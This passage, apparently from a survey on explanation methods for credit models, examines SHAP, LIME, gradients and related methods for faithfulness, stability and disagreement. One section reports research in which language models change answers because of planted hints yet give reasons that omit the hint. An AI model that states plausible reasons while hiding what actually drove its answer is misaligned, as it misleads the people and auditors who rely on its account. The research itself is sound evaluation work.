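All these proofs allow for the worst-case model in the class, and training on real data might rarely produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. They tried to tell from the attributions alone whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.

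SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. So the problem also occurs in models that weren't constructed for a proof. However, the test treats a large positive SHAP value as meaning that raising the feature raises the output, which the definition of SHAP doesn't imply. The results therefore partly reflect this misreading, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses attributions in the same way.

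Their theorem about average performance is less convincing. According to the theorem, for models of the form $ax^k-x$ with a random $a$, the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ is wrong at least a quarter of the time. For $k=2$ and background data that average zero, direct calculation gives an error rate of 29 to 31%. But if the background is a single case at $x=0.8$, which also meets their stated conditions, the error rate is only about 2%.

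The definition of Günther and colleagues is also strict about what counts as ruled out. A pattern of decisions remains possible if any model could produce it, however unlikely the sample would be under that model. For example, an anchor with precision 0.95 is uninformative for deep trees under the theorem, because the 5% of exceptions could include any particular people the reader asks about. But if ten random applicants satisfy the rule, the chance that all ten are exceptions is about one in ten trillion, so most people would say they had learned something about those ten from the anchor. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future work, and anchors could look considerably better under it.

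The same strictness affects the paper's result on multiple explanations. If one explanation of a given type is uninformative for a class, any finite number of them is too (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). Changing the model on a tiny part of the input space is enough to match each explanation, so the model can still vary elsewhere. But the toy example has only four types of applicant, and there one more decision is enough to tell $f$ from $h$, even without an explanation, because someone with only high debt gets a 0 from $f$ and a 1 from $h$.

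Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many cases and drop the features with small averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) consider it safe to drop a feature only if it does not influence the output anywhere the data lie. A small average alone shouldn't reassure a validator, because in the example from Létoffé and colleagues a feature had a SHAP value of 0 for a case whose output depended on it.

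Günther and colleagues limit their conclusions to tabular data and leave text and language models for later work. They also reject the conclusion that explanations are useless. A validator who uses LIME to look for bugs can check each suspicion directly, as Ribeiro and colleagues could with the word "Posting", so a misleading hint wastes only some time. But a refused applicant usually has only the lender's report, and the theorems apply to that applicant even if the lender is honest and computes everything exactly.

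### Adding guarantees to an explanation

A lender could make its explanations more useful by publishing some facts about the model along with them. For gradients, the relevant fact is how quickly the gradient can change near the applicant. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then for any case $y$ in that neighbourhood

$$\bigl|f(y)-f(x_0)-\nabla f(x_0)^{\top}(y-x_0)\bigr|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert y-x_0\rVert^2.$$

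Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with such a guarantee is informative even if the reader knows only that the model is smooth and its gradient bounded. Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.62, the lender refuses scores above 0.5, and the gradient is 0.04 for every £1,000 of debt. Repaying £5,000 should lower the score by about 0.20, to 0.42. If $\beta$ is 0.002, the error is at most 0.025, and the applicant can be sure of acceptance, provided nothing else changes. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the error can reach 0.25, so the new score could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.67.

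A limit on how quickly the score itself changes is enough for a counterfactual to reveal decisions at nearby inputs. Suppose the refused applicant would have scored 0.44 with an income of £45,000, and a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than 0.01. Then the lender would accept the applicant at any income above £39,000 and below £51,000. Without that limit, the lender could still refuse the applicant at £45,100.

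Bilodeau and colleagues note that their impossibility result for SHAP still holds even if there is a limit on how quickly any possible model's output can change, because the attribution still depends on the model's outputs for inputs far from the applicant's.

Smoothness guarantees aren't available for every model either. A tree's output jumps at each split, so no finite limit on its rate of change applies, and the lender would have to publish the tree's depth instead. But many credit models add up hundreds of trees. A sum of 400 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 1,200, and the theorem's guarantee is practically useless for trees that deep. A useful guarantee for these models would have to describe something other than depth. The reader also needs some reason to believe the guarantee, and there are impossibility results for auditing too.

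Exact explanations need no guarantee about the rest of the model. Létoffé and colleagues describe methods that use logic to find a smallest set of features whose values make the prediction certain, which amounts to an anchor with precision 1. For the refused applicant, the set must contain both factors under $f$, while either factor is enough under $h$. Sampling can't establish this certainty. If 1,000 random cases that satisfy a rule include no exceptions, exceptions could still make up to about 0.3% of all such cases, at 95% confidence. The logical methods avoid this problem by working from a formal description of the model, which an applicant or outside auditor may not have.

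Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding on the question and then running the model on the cases that answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. By their formula, five random queries detect such an effect with 92% probability and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. The refused applicant's question needs only one query, in which the lender changes "high debt" to "no" on the application. The model then gives a score of 0 under $f$ and 1 under $h$.

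## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Researchers test explanation methods with experiments as well as theorems. They create a dataset or build a model so that they know the right reasons in advance, then check whether a method finds them.

"The right reasons" can mean two things, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The phrase can refer to the process that generated the data, such as the formula that decides which simulated borrowers default, or to the behaviour of the trained model, which may have picked up a different pattern. An explanation can therefore be right about the model but wrong about why the simulated borrowers default. Some alarming results look less alarming once it is clear which of the two the researchers checked explanations against.

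### The Bank of England simulation

Cickovic and Serafino tested four explanation methods on invented data in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In one, the features were independent. In the other, most were weakly correlated and a few strongly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which they describe as typical of credit-risk and economic data. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the weights give the true order of importance.

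On each dataset they trained four models: linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. To each model they applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the true one, for the top ten features, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times. Their measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation,

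$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. It is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed one. With ten features, a method that put the most important one last and kept the other nine in the right order would get 0.45.

With independent features, all four methods scored close to 1 in nearly every run. With correlated features, the median scores typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, scores varied widely between runs, and some were negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up. A real bank has only one dataset, so it couldn't tell whether its run was one of the inaccurate ones.

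Cickovic and Serafino conclude that under realistic conditions these methods make it harder to see "which features are genuinely driving a model's behaviour". This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because they compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what the trained models had learned. When two features are correlated, a random forest can predict well while relying on the wrong one. A perfectly faithful explanation of that forest would then get a low score.

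An extreme case is the earlier lender whose model uses only high debt, in a population where high debt and missed payments always occur together. Suppose that missed payments are the real cause of default. The marginal SHAP report, which attributes the prediction only to high debt, is then right about the model but completely wrong about the borrowers. An explanation that attributed the prediction to missed payments would misdescribe the model, yet it would get a perfect score if judged against the real cause of default.

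Linear regression gives a partial check on what caused the drop. For a linear model with weight $\beta_j$ on feature $j$, three of the four methods have simple formulas:

- The partial dependence plot is a straight line with slope $\beta_j$.
- The marginal SHAP value is $\beta_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average.
- Permutation raises the mean squared error by $2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$ on average.

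None of these depends on how feature $j$ is correlated with the others. If the fitted weights are right and the features have the same spread, all three methods rank the features correctly however correlated they are. So any drop for linear regression must come from errors in the fitted weights, unequal spreads or the software's settings, not from the independence assumption blamed in the post. For the random forest and the neural network, both causes are possible and the experiment can't separate them. Comparing the rankings with each trained model's own behaviour would have separated them.

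The results support warning banks not to read a feature ranking as a list of what makes people default, but they don't establish that SHAP misreports which inputs a credit model uses. The post's suggestion to group correlated features and explain the groups seems sensible whether the aim is to explain the model or to explain why people default. In the debt example, a single group called "debt and payment history" gets all the attribution, which is correct both for what the model uses and for what makes borrowers default.

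### Explaining the model and explaining the data

Researchers often treat explanations of a model as findings about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, and that another 15% used ambiguous wording. One of the papers they criticise claimed that its SHAP values showed what makes hotel guests satisfied.

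Their own demonstration uses 5,000 simulated loan applicants and an approval rule that is a weighted sum of ten features. Credit score has the largest weight, 5, and being married has a small positive weight, 0.1. They trained a neural network to predict the decisions with 86% accuracy, then ran SHAP on one applicant they call John. He is 61 and married, earns about $66,000, has had no late payments in two years, and got the loan. SHAP gave late payments the largest positive value and marriage the largest negative one. A reader might wrongly conclude that late payments help and marriage hurts.

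Ragodos and colleagues present both as failures of alignment with the data, but they have quite different causes. The true weight on late payments is negative. John has none, against an average of 12, so the formula above multiplies a negative weight by a negative difference and gives a positive SHAP value. That value correctly reflects that his clean record helped him. The mistake is to read it as the effect of having more late payments.

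Marriage is different, because a correct explanation of a correct model would give it a small positive value. The network may have learned the wrong sign, which is easy with such a small weight, and the SHAP value may reflect that accurately. Or the SHAP estimate itself may be wrong. Comparing the explanation with the true rule doesn't show which happened.

The same issue affects their larger test, on 100 datasets with 3 to 100 independent features. With more than about 20 features, the sign of the SHAP value matched the sign of the true weight less than half the time on average, which they call worse than random guessing. But an applicant is about as likely to be below average on a feature as above it, so exact SHAP values for a perfect model would also match only about half the time. Ragodos and colleagues propose dividing each SHAP value by the applicant's difference from the average on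 that feature. On the loan data, this raised the average rank agreement from near 0 to about 0.6, so much of the apparent failure came from treating contributions as weights.

Even when the network's AUC was 0.99, neither SHAP nor LIME recovered the true effects reliably. Both did better overall when Ragodos and colleagues made the features independent. They conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the data but can't confirm them. A SHAP report may therefore give a lender a fair basis for telling John why the model approved him, but a poor basis for advising other people on how to become safer borrowers.

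### Building the model by hand

Testing explanations of a model requires knowing what the model does, and training makes that uncertain. When an explanation of a trained model scores badly, the explanation method may be at fault, or the model may never have learned the intended rule. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) is named after this ambiguity.

*XAI-Units* avoids this problem by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network performs one known kind of calculation. One network has features that cancel others, motivated by the example of a hospital model in which a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In another, a value of zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero would, and a method that multiplies by the feature's value will wrongly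 give it no credit. The tests also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods. Catching such faults may be the most practical use of hand-built models, since a bank's validators could run the tests in an afternoon before using the software on real applicants.

Knowing the whole model still doesn't settle what the right attribution is. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti define the true importance of a component $S_j$ of the input as the change in output when they remove it:

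$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

This definition is reasonable, but it is also the formula for feature ablation, so the benchmark favours that method, just as the faithfulness estimate did. It would count SHAP's 3/8 for each factor under model $f$ as an error. The paper tests nine methods on images, tables and time series and reports significant limitations. Some of these may result from the choice of definition, so a validator should check the definition before using such a benchmark to pick a method.

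### Planted shortcuts

Validators often want to know only whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Researchers test explanations on this by planting a shortcut in the training data, but a model might ignore the shortcut and use the legitimate features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) addresses this by first reassigning the labels, to weaken the link between the existing features and the outcome, and then adding a new feature, such as a watermark on a medical image, that predicts the new labels. A model that predicts the new labels accurately must be using the watermark.

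In a loan version of this experiment, a researcher tosses a coin for each past application, records "repaid" for heads and "defaulted" for tails, and writes the result into the file as a branch code. Nothing else in the file predicts the coin, so a model that is right on 95% of new files must be using the branch code. An explanation that attributes the model's predictions mostly to income is therefore wrong.

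Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models that verifiably relied on planted signals. They tested three types of explanation: feature attributions, explanations based on human-understandable concepts, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction. None was effective at detecting the signals when the user didn't know in advance what to look for, especially when the signal had no visible outline, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also pointed to spurious signals in models that didn't use them. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some methods are more prone than others to such false positives.

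LIME did succeed with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, where anybody can see the word and tell that it has nothing to do with religion. Columns in a loan file also have names, so obvious errors, such as the use of a customer ID, should be easier to spot than a blur. A postcode that stands in for ethnicity is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary thing for a lender to use.

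*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. It measures how much information explanations carry about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, and finds a significant amount even when nobody names the signal in advance. This is compatible with the result of Adebayo and colleagues, since the information can be present without a person being able to find it. A statistical comparison of many explanations might detect it when a validator who looks at a few would not. For now, the presence or absence of a shortcut in the explanations isn't enough reason for an auditor to condemn or clear a model.

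### Scrambling the model

An easier test can be run without knowing the right explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation. They tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image model supposedly relied on. First, they replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

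Maps based on plain gradients changed when the network was randomised, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative values as it works backwards through the network, barely changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its values had no correlation with the originals when their signs were taken into account, but a bird was still recognisable in the map of a largely randomised network, so somebody judging by eye would probably have accepted that map.

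Later papers questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the results. When a picture shows a single digit on an empty background, a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and the digit is also the correct answer. They built pictures that paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the test.

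Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. Random noise does extremely well on the test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Also, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake is still irrelevant to the output, and a faithful map should stay the same there. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods when they blurred out the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output.

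The test still sets a minimum requirement, because an explanation that stays the same when the model's behaviour changes completely isn't about the model. But *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) notes that a changed explanation isn't necessarily correct, and Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. The test is especially weak for LIME and SHAP as banks use them. Both work from the model's outputs, so if scrambling changes the outputs, the explanations will nearly always change too.

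The idea can also provide a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity. The paper reports similar results from a language model with random parameters, whose internal values could still predict to some extent whether a film review was positive. It recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and counting only results that exceed those from the copy. If SHAP gives an equally neat explanation for a randomised credit model, a validator can't take neatness as evidence that the explanation of the real model is right.

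### Reasons that language models state

Users can ask a language model for its reasons directly, and its explanation reads far more naturally than a list of SHAP values. The model's calculation involves billions of numbers, so nobody can write down its true reasons and compare them with the explanation, but researchers can plant a reason. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular option, and keep the cases in which the model's answer switches to that option. In those cases the cue almost certainly caused the switch, so a complete explanation would mention it.

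Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using cues such as an answer suggested in the question. *Position*, a paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu on explainability rules in finance, cites the result that made the method famous, in which only 1 of 426 biased answers came with an explanation that acknowledged the cue. The other explanations gave plausible arguments for answers that the model had chosen for another reason.

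Developers have since trained reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to write out long working (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three of them with ordinary models. A second language model judged whether the working described the cue's influence, and merely repeating the cue did not count. The table gives the share of switched answers whose working passed.

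| Planted cue | Qwen (reasoning) | Gemini (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the right option in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A false record of the model's own earlier answer | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
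| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The improvement is large when the cue is an explicit opinion and absent when it is a user's mild doubt, which may be the most common of these cues in real conversations. The figures slightly understate how often models acknowledge cues that influenced them, because models switch answers 1 to 5% of the time for no particular reason, and those switches were not caused by the cue. Chua and Evans suspect that the earlier training of ordinary models rewarded convincing text over candid text. When they asked GPT-4o to grade pairs of answers, it preferred the ones that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the graders that developers use.

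In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the broadest test of models whose parameters anyone can download. Twelve reasoning models answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model family and training method predicted it better than the number of parameters did. Young cites a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

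A keyword search of the same runs found that the influence was acknowledged in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of what is in the working. Either way, a customer refused by a language model would normally see the final answer and not the working, so the encouraging figures for the working don't apply to what the customer reads.

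The percentages also depend on which classifier is used. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user states an opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Anthropic had reported that several Claude models now seldom follow planted hints, which would make the test useless. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that every one still followed wrong hints some of the time. Models with downloadable parameters acknowledged the hints most. Among OpenAI's models, acknowledgement declined, with GPT-5 mentioning the hints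 fairly often and GPT-5.6 rarely. However, only a summary of the newer closed models' reasoning is released, and it may leave out some of the mentions. An outside auditor would have the same problem, because they would see only the summary too.

The replication also failed to reproduce the 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with a recent judge model, which gave a far higher rate. A judge from the period of the original study gave a rate close to the published number. Small differences between studies from different years therefore mean little, but the rise from 1 in 426 is much too large for the choice of judge to explain.

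All thirty models acknowledged hints less often when the hint was right than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes solve a question on a second attempt without help. Removing the questions where this happened reduced the gap to 19 points. This is a concern for lending, where the most worrying cues, such as postcodes, often do point to the statistically right answer.

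Whether models acknowledge a cue also depends on how it is presented. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models acknowledged explicit preferences more often than implied ones in all 22 comparisons, even after allowing for how clear the models found each cue. Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave models pairs of logically contradictory yes/no questions without hints and found that some models gave the same answer to both, supporting it with different arguments. Reasoning models did this too, but less often.

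Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole approach, arguing that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any readable account has to leave out most of the calculation. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when allowed to generate more text. Part of that rise could occur simply because more answers give more chances to mention the hint. If a quarter of single answers mention it, at least one in a batch of ten will do so 94% of the time, but an applicant who gets a single letter would still see it mentioned only a quarter of the time.

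The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is fair, but it matters more to a researcher who studies how models reason than to a refused applicant. If the note "the branch manager would rather not" in the file turned an acceptance into a refusal, a letter that lists only income and debt omits the reason the applicant most needs, even if everything in it is true.

An auditor can run this test on a lender's language model by adding such a note to a sample of files and comparing the decisions with and without it. The comparison reveals the note's influence whether or not the stated reasons mention it. Acknowledging a cue more often does not necessarily make a model less influenced by it. In experiments with models that read both images and text, *Beyond What They Say* (2026) found that adding a misleading text cue could make the models acknowledge cues more often and also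 make more of the errors the cues pointed to.

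## How often explanations of the same decision disagree

A bank that explains why it refused an applicant has no known right answer to check the explanation against, but it can check whether different explanations of the refusal agree. The reasons it gives might change if it used a different explanation method, ran the same method again, or had trained another equally accurate model. Researchers have measured all three kinds of disagreement, which have different causes and therefore different remedies.

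### Two measures of agreement

Suppose two methods explain the same refusal and produce these invented attributions, where a positive number means that the feature raised the risk score:

| Feature | Explanation A | Rank in A | Explanation B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 0.25 | 2 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Income | 0.12 | 3 | −0.10 | 4 |
| Loan amount | 0.08 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |
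| Age of account | −0.05 | 5 | −0.03 | 6 |
| Years at address | 0.02 | 6 | 0.04 | 5 |

Top-k agreement is the share of the $k$ most important features that the two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement}_k=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k},$$

where $T_k$ is the set of $k$ features with the largest values, ignoring signs. For $k=3$, both sets contain debt and missed payments, so the agreement is 2/3. It is 0 for $k=1$, 1/2 for $k=2$ and 1 for $k=4$, so the figure means little without $k$.

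Rank correlation compares the whole order. The ranks differ by 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 12. Spearman's formula, which the Bank of England experiment also used, gives

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 12}{6\,(6^2-1)}\approx 0.66.$$

The two results look alike but have different baselines. Two random rankings of six features would share half of their top three on average, while their rank correlation would average 0. Neither measure reflects that income counts against the applicant in A and for them in B, which is probably the difference the applicant would care about most.

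### Different methods on one decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign, but 24 thought the numbers that methods gave to features weren't comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues used these answers to define six measures, including the two above and stricter versions that require shared features to have the same sign or position.

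They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. To keep sampling error small, they generally increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which have 20 features instead of 7. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions.

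Top-5 agreement on COMPAS looked better than most of the other measures, but this isn't very reassuring. COMPAS has only seven features, so two top-five lists chosen at random would share 71% of their features on average, and always at least 60%.

More recent credit data show a similar pattern for rankings of features across all applicants. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features. The reported correlation implies that the two methods ordered 8 of the 28 possible pairs of those shared features differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

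Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, in only 7%. About a third of the stated reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

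Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two proposed a metric such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or had no answer, represents 12 of these 14 people.

Defenders of the methods usually say that they answer different questions, and this explains much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found. Suppose a score equals 2 × debt + 1 × loan amount, and an applicant has a debt of 1 and a loan of 5. The gradient measures how fast the score changes with each feature. It is 2 for debt and 1 for the loan, so debt ranks first. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's values measures how much of the score each feature makes up. This gives 2 for debt and 5 for the loan, so the loan ranks first.

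For a linear score, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, gives the same answer as the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients gives the same answer as Gradient × Input if the reference case is all zeros. In the experiments on COMPAS, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. This can happen even when all four methods work correctly. Günther and colleagues likewise attribute conflicting explanations to the limits of any local explanation rather than to bad algorithms.

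This defence makes the methods less to blame, but the bank still has to choose which question its explanation answers. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in refusal letters, and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices and left others open. An applicant who receives a list of "main reasons" won't know which question the bank chose.

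### When methods agree

Explanation methods sometimes agree closely. Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, built a security system that rates how suspicious a session on Amazon's cloud service is and can restrict it. LIME and SHAP gave the same top three features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases. Agreement is easier with only eight features, but two random choices of three would match in just 1 case out of 56.

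The result is weaker evidence about explanation methods than it looks. LIME explained an Isolation Forest, a model that flags unusual cases, while SHAP explained an XGBoost model, so the study did not compare two explanations of the same model's decision. The data were also synthetic. Pandey and colleagues labelled them by ranges of a risk score that is mostly a weighted sum of the eight features. The three features with the largest weights were also the three that SHAP ranked highest overall, but almost any reasonable method would probably find them.

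Krishna and colleagues found high agreement on photographs too, for a single model, when LIME and KernelSHAP rated regions of each picture. The two methods had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001 on the same photographs, so agreement depends heavily on which methods are compared and what counts as a feature.

Even near-perfect agreement doesn't show that explanations are faithful. It would be strong evidence if the methods made independent mistakes, but LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related. The same problem weakened the LIME–SHAP similarity score for whole models. Both methods rank the refused applicant's two risk factors as equal under models $f$ and $h$, but paying off the debt lowers the score only under $f$.

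Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods as a training objective, which lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. This could make the model easier to explain. But once training rewards agreement, a validator needs another test of whether the explanations have become more accurate.

### The same method run again

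LIME draws its perturbed cases at random, so a second run can give different coefficients. Khadka and colleagues note that narrow kernels make this worse, because only a few nearby cases then have much influence on the result. KernelSHAP's results can also vary, because it samples groups of features and because the analyst usually draws the background data at random.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations vary between runs for a random forest that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people with five runs of LIME and three of KernelSHAP. The median rank correlation between runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and the top three features were typically the same. A bank with results like these could reasonably disregard the variation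 between runs.

Other settings are much less stable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times per case on a fixed neural network, each time drawing 100 new background cases, a sample size widely used in official SHAP tutorials. On a small German credit dataset, two runs gave different leading features in 4.4% of comparisons. On the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, the figure was 42.9%, and for 67.7% of borrowers the five runs did not all give the same leading feature.

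The larger dataset has only ten features, so the software could evaluate every possible group of them. Nearly all of the variation must therefore come from the choice of background cases. Patel seems to have used the same 40 background cases throughout, which may be why KernelSHAP's explanations varied so little in that study. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features in the larger dataset have small, similar values, so a slight shift is enough to reorder them.

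They report the following for one applicant in the German data, whom the model rated a bad credit risk with a probability of 94%:

| Feature | Runs with the feature in the top three (out of 5) | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 3 | 1–4 |
| Checking account | 3 | 1–5 |
| Credit amount | 3 | 1–6 |
| Credit history | 3 | 3–11 |
| Loan duration | 2 | 2–5 |
| Existing credits | 1 | 2–11 |

By these counts, two runs shared an average of 1.3 of their top three features, a top-3 agreement of 0.43. This applicant was unusual, since for the median applicant in the dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four runs. But the model's confidence in this decision was very high, so a bank couldn't use confidence to identify cases with stable explanations.

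Whether explanations look stable also depends on the measure. Almost none of Hwang and colleagues' runs differed by more than their random baseline when measured by the distance between lists of SHAP values, even where the leading feature kept changing. Patel found the reverse when rounding people's ages to the midpoints of three broad ranges before giving them to the model. The rounding typically moved age's share of the total SHAP attribution by about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for a simple rerun, but the top three features stayed the same. It also changed 5.8% of the model's decisions, so some of the movement reflects real changes in the model's output. A validator should therefore check both the ranking and the sizes. Hwang and colleagues cite two similar stability indices that Visani and colleagues published for LIME in 2022. One measures whether repeated runs select the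 same features, and the other measures whether their coefficients agree.

The simplest remedy is to fix and report the settings, including the random seed, so that an auditor can reproduce the explanation exactly. However, the applicant in the table would still have received different reasons under another seed, and a lender could choose the seed whose reasons it preferred.

Using more background cases reduces the noise. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of run pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. A popular shortcut is to replace random background cases with a summary of the data made by K-means, which groups similar cases and keeps one representative of each group. This nearly eliminated the variation between runs. For a decision tree, though, 89% of the K-means explanations had a different top three from an explanation based on all the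 training data, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. The K-means explanations used a different comparison, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but a bank that chose them for their stability would have unintentionally changed the top three reasons it gave for most decisions.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

When high debt and missed payments always occur together, as in the earlier example, a model that uses only debt and a model that uses only missed payments make identical decisions for different reasons. Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a "Rashomon quartet": on the same synthetic data, four models predict about equally well, but their explanations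 differ widely.

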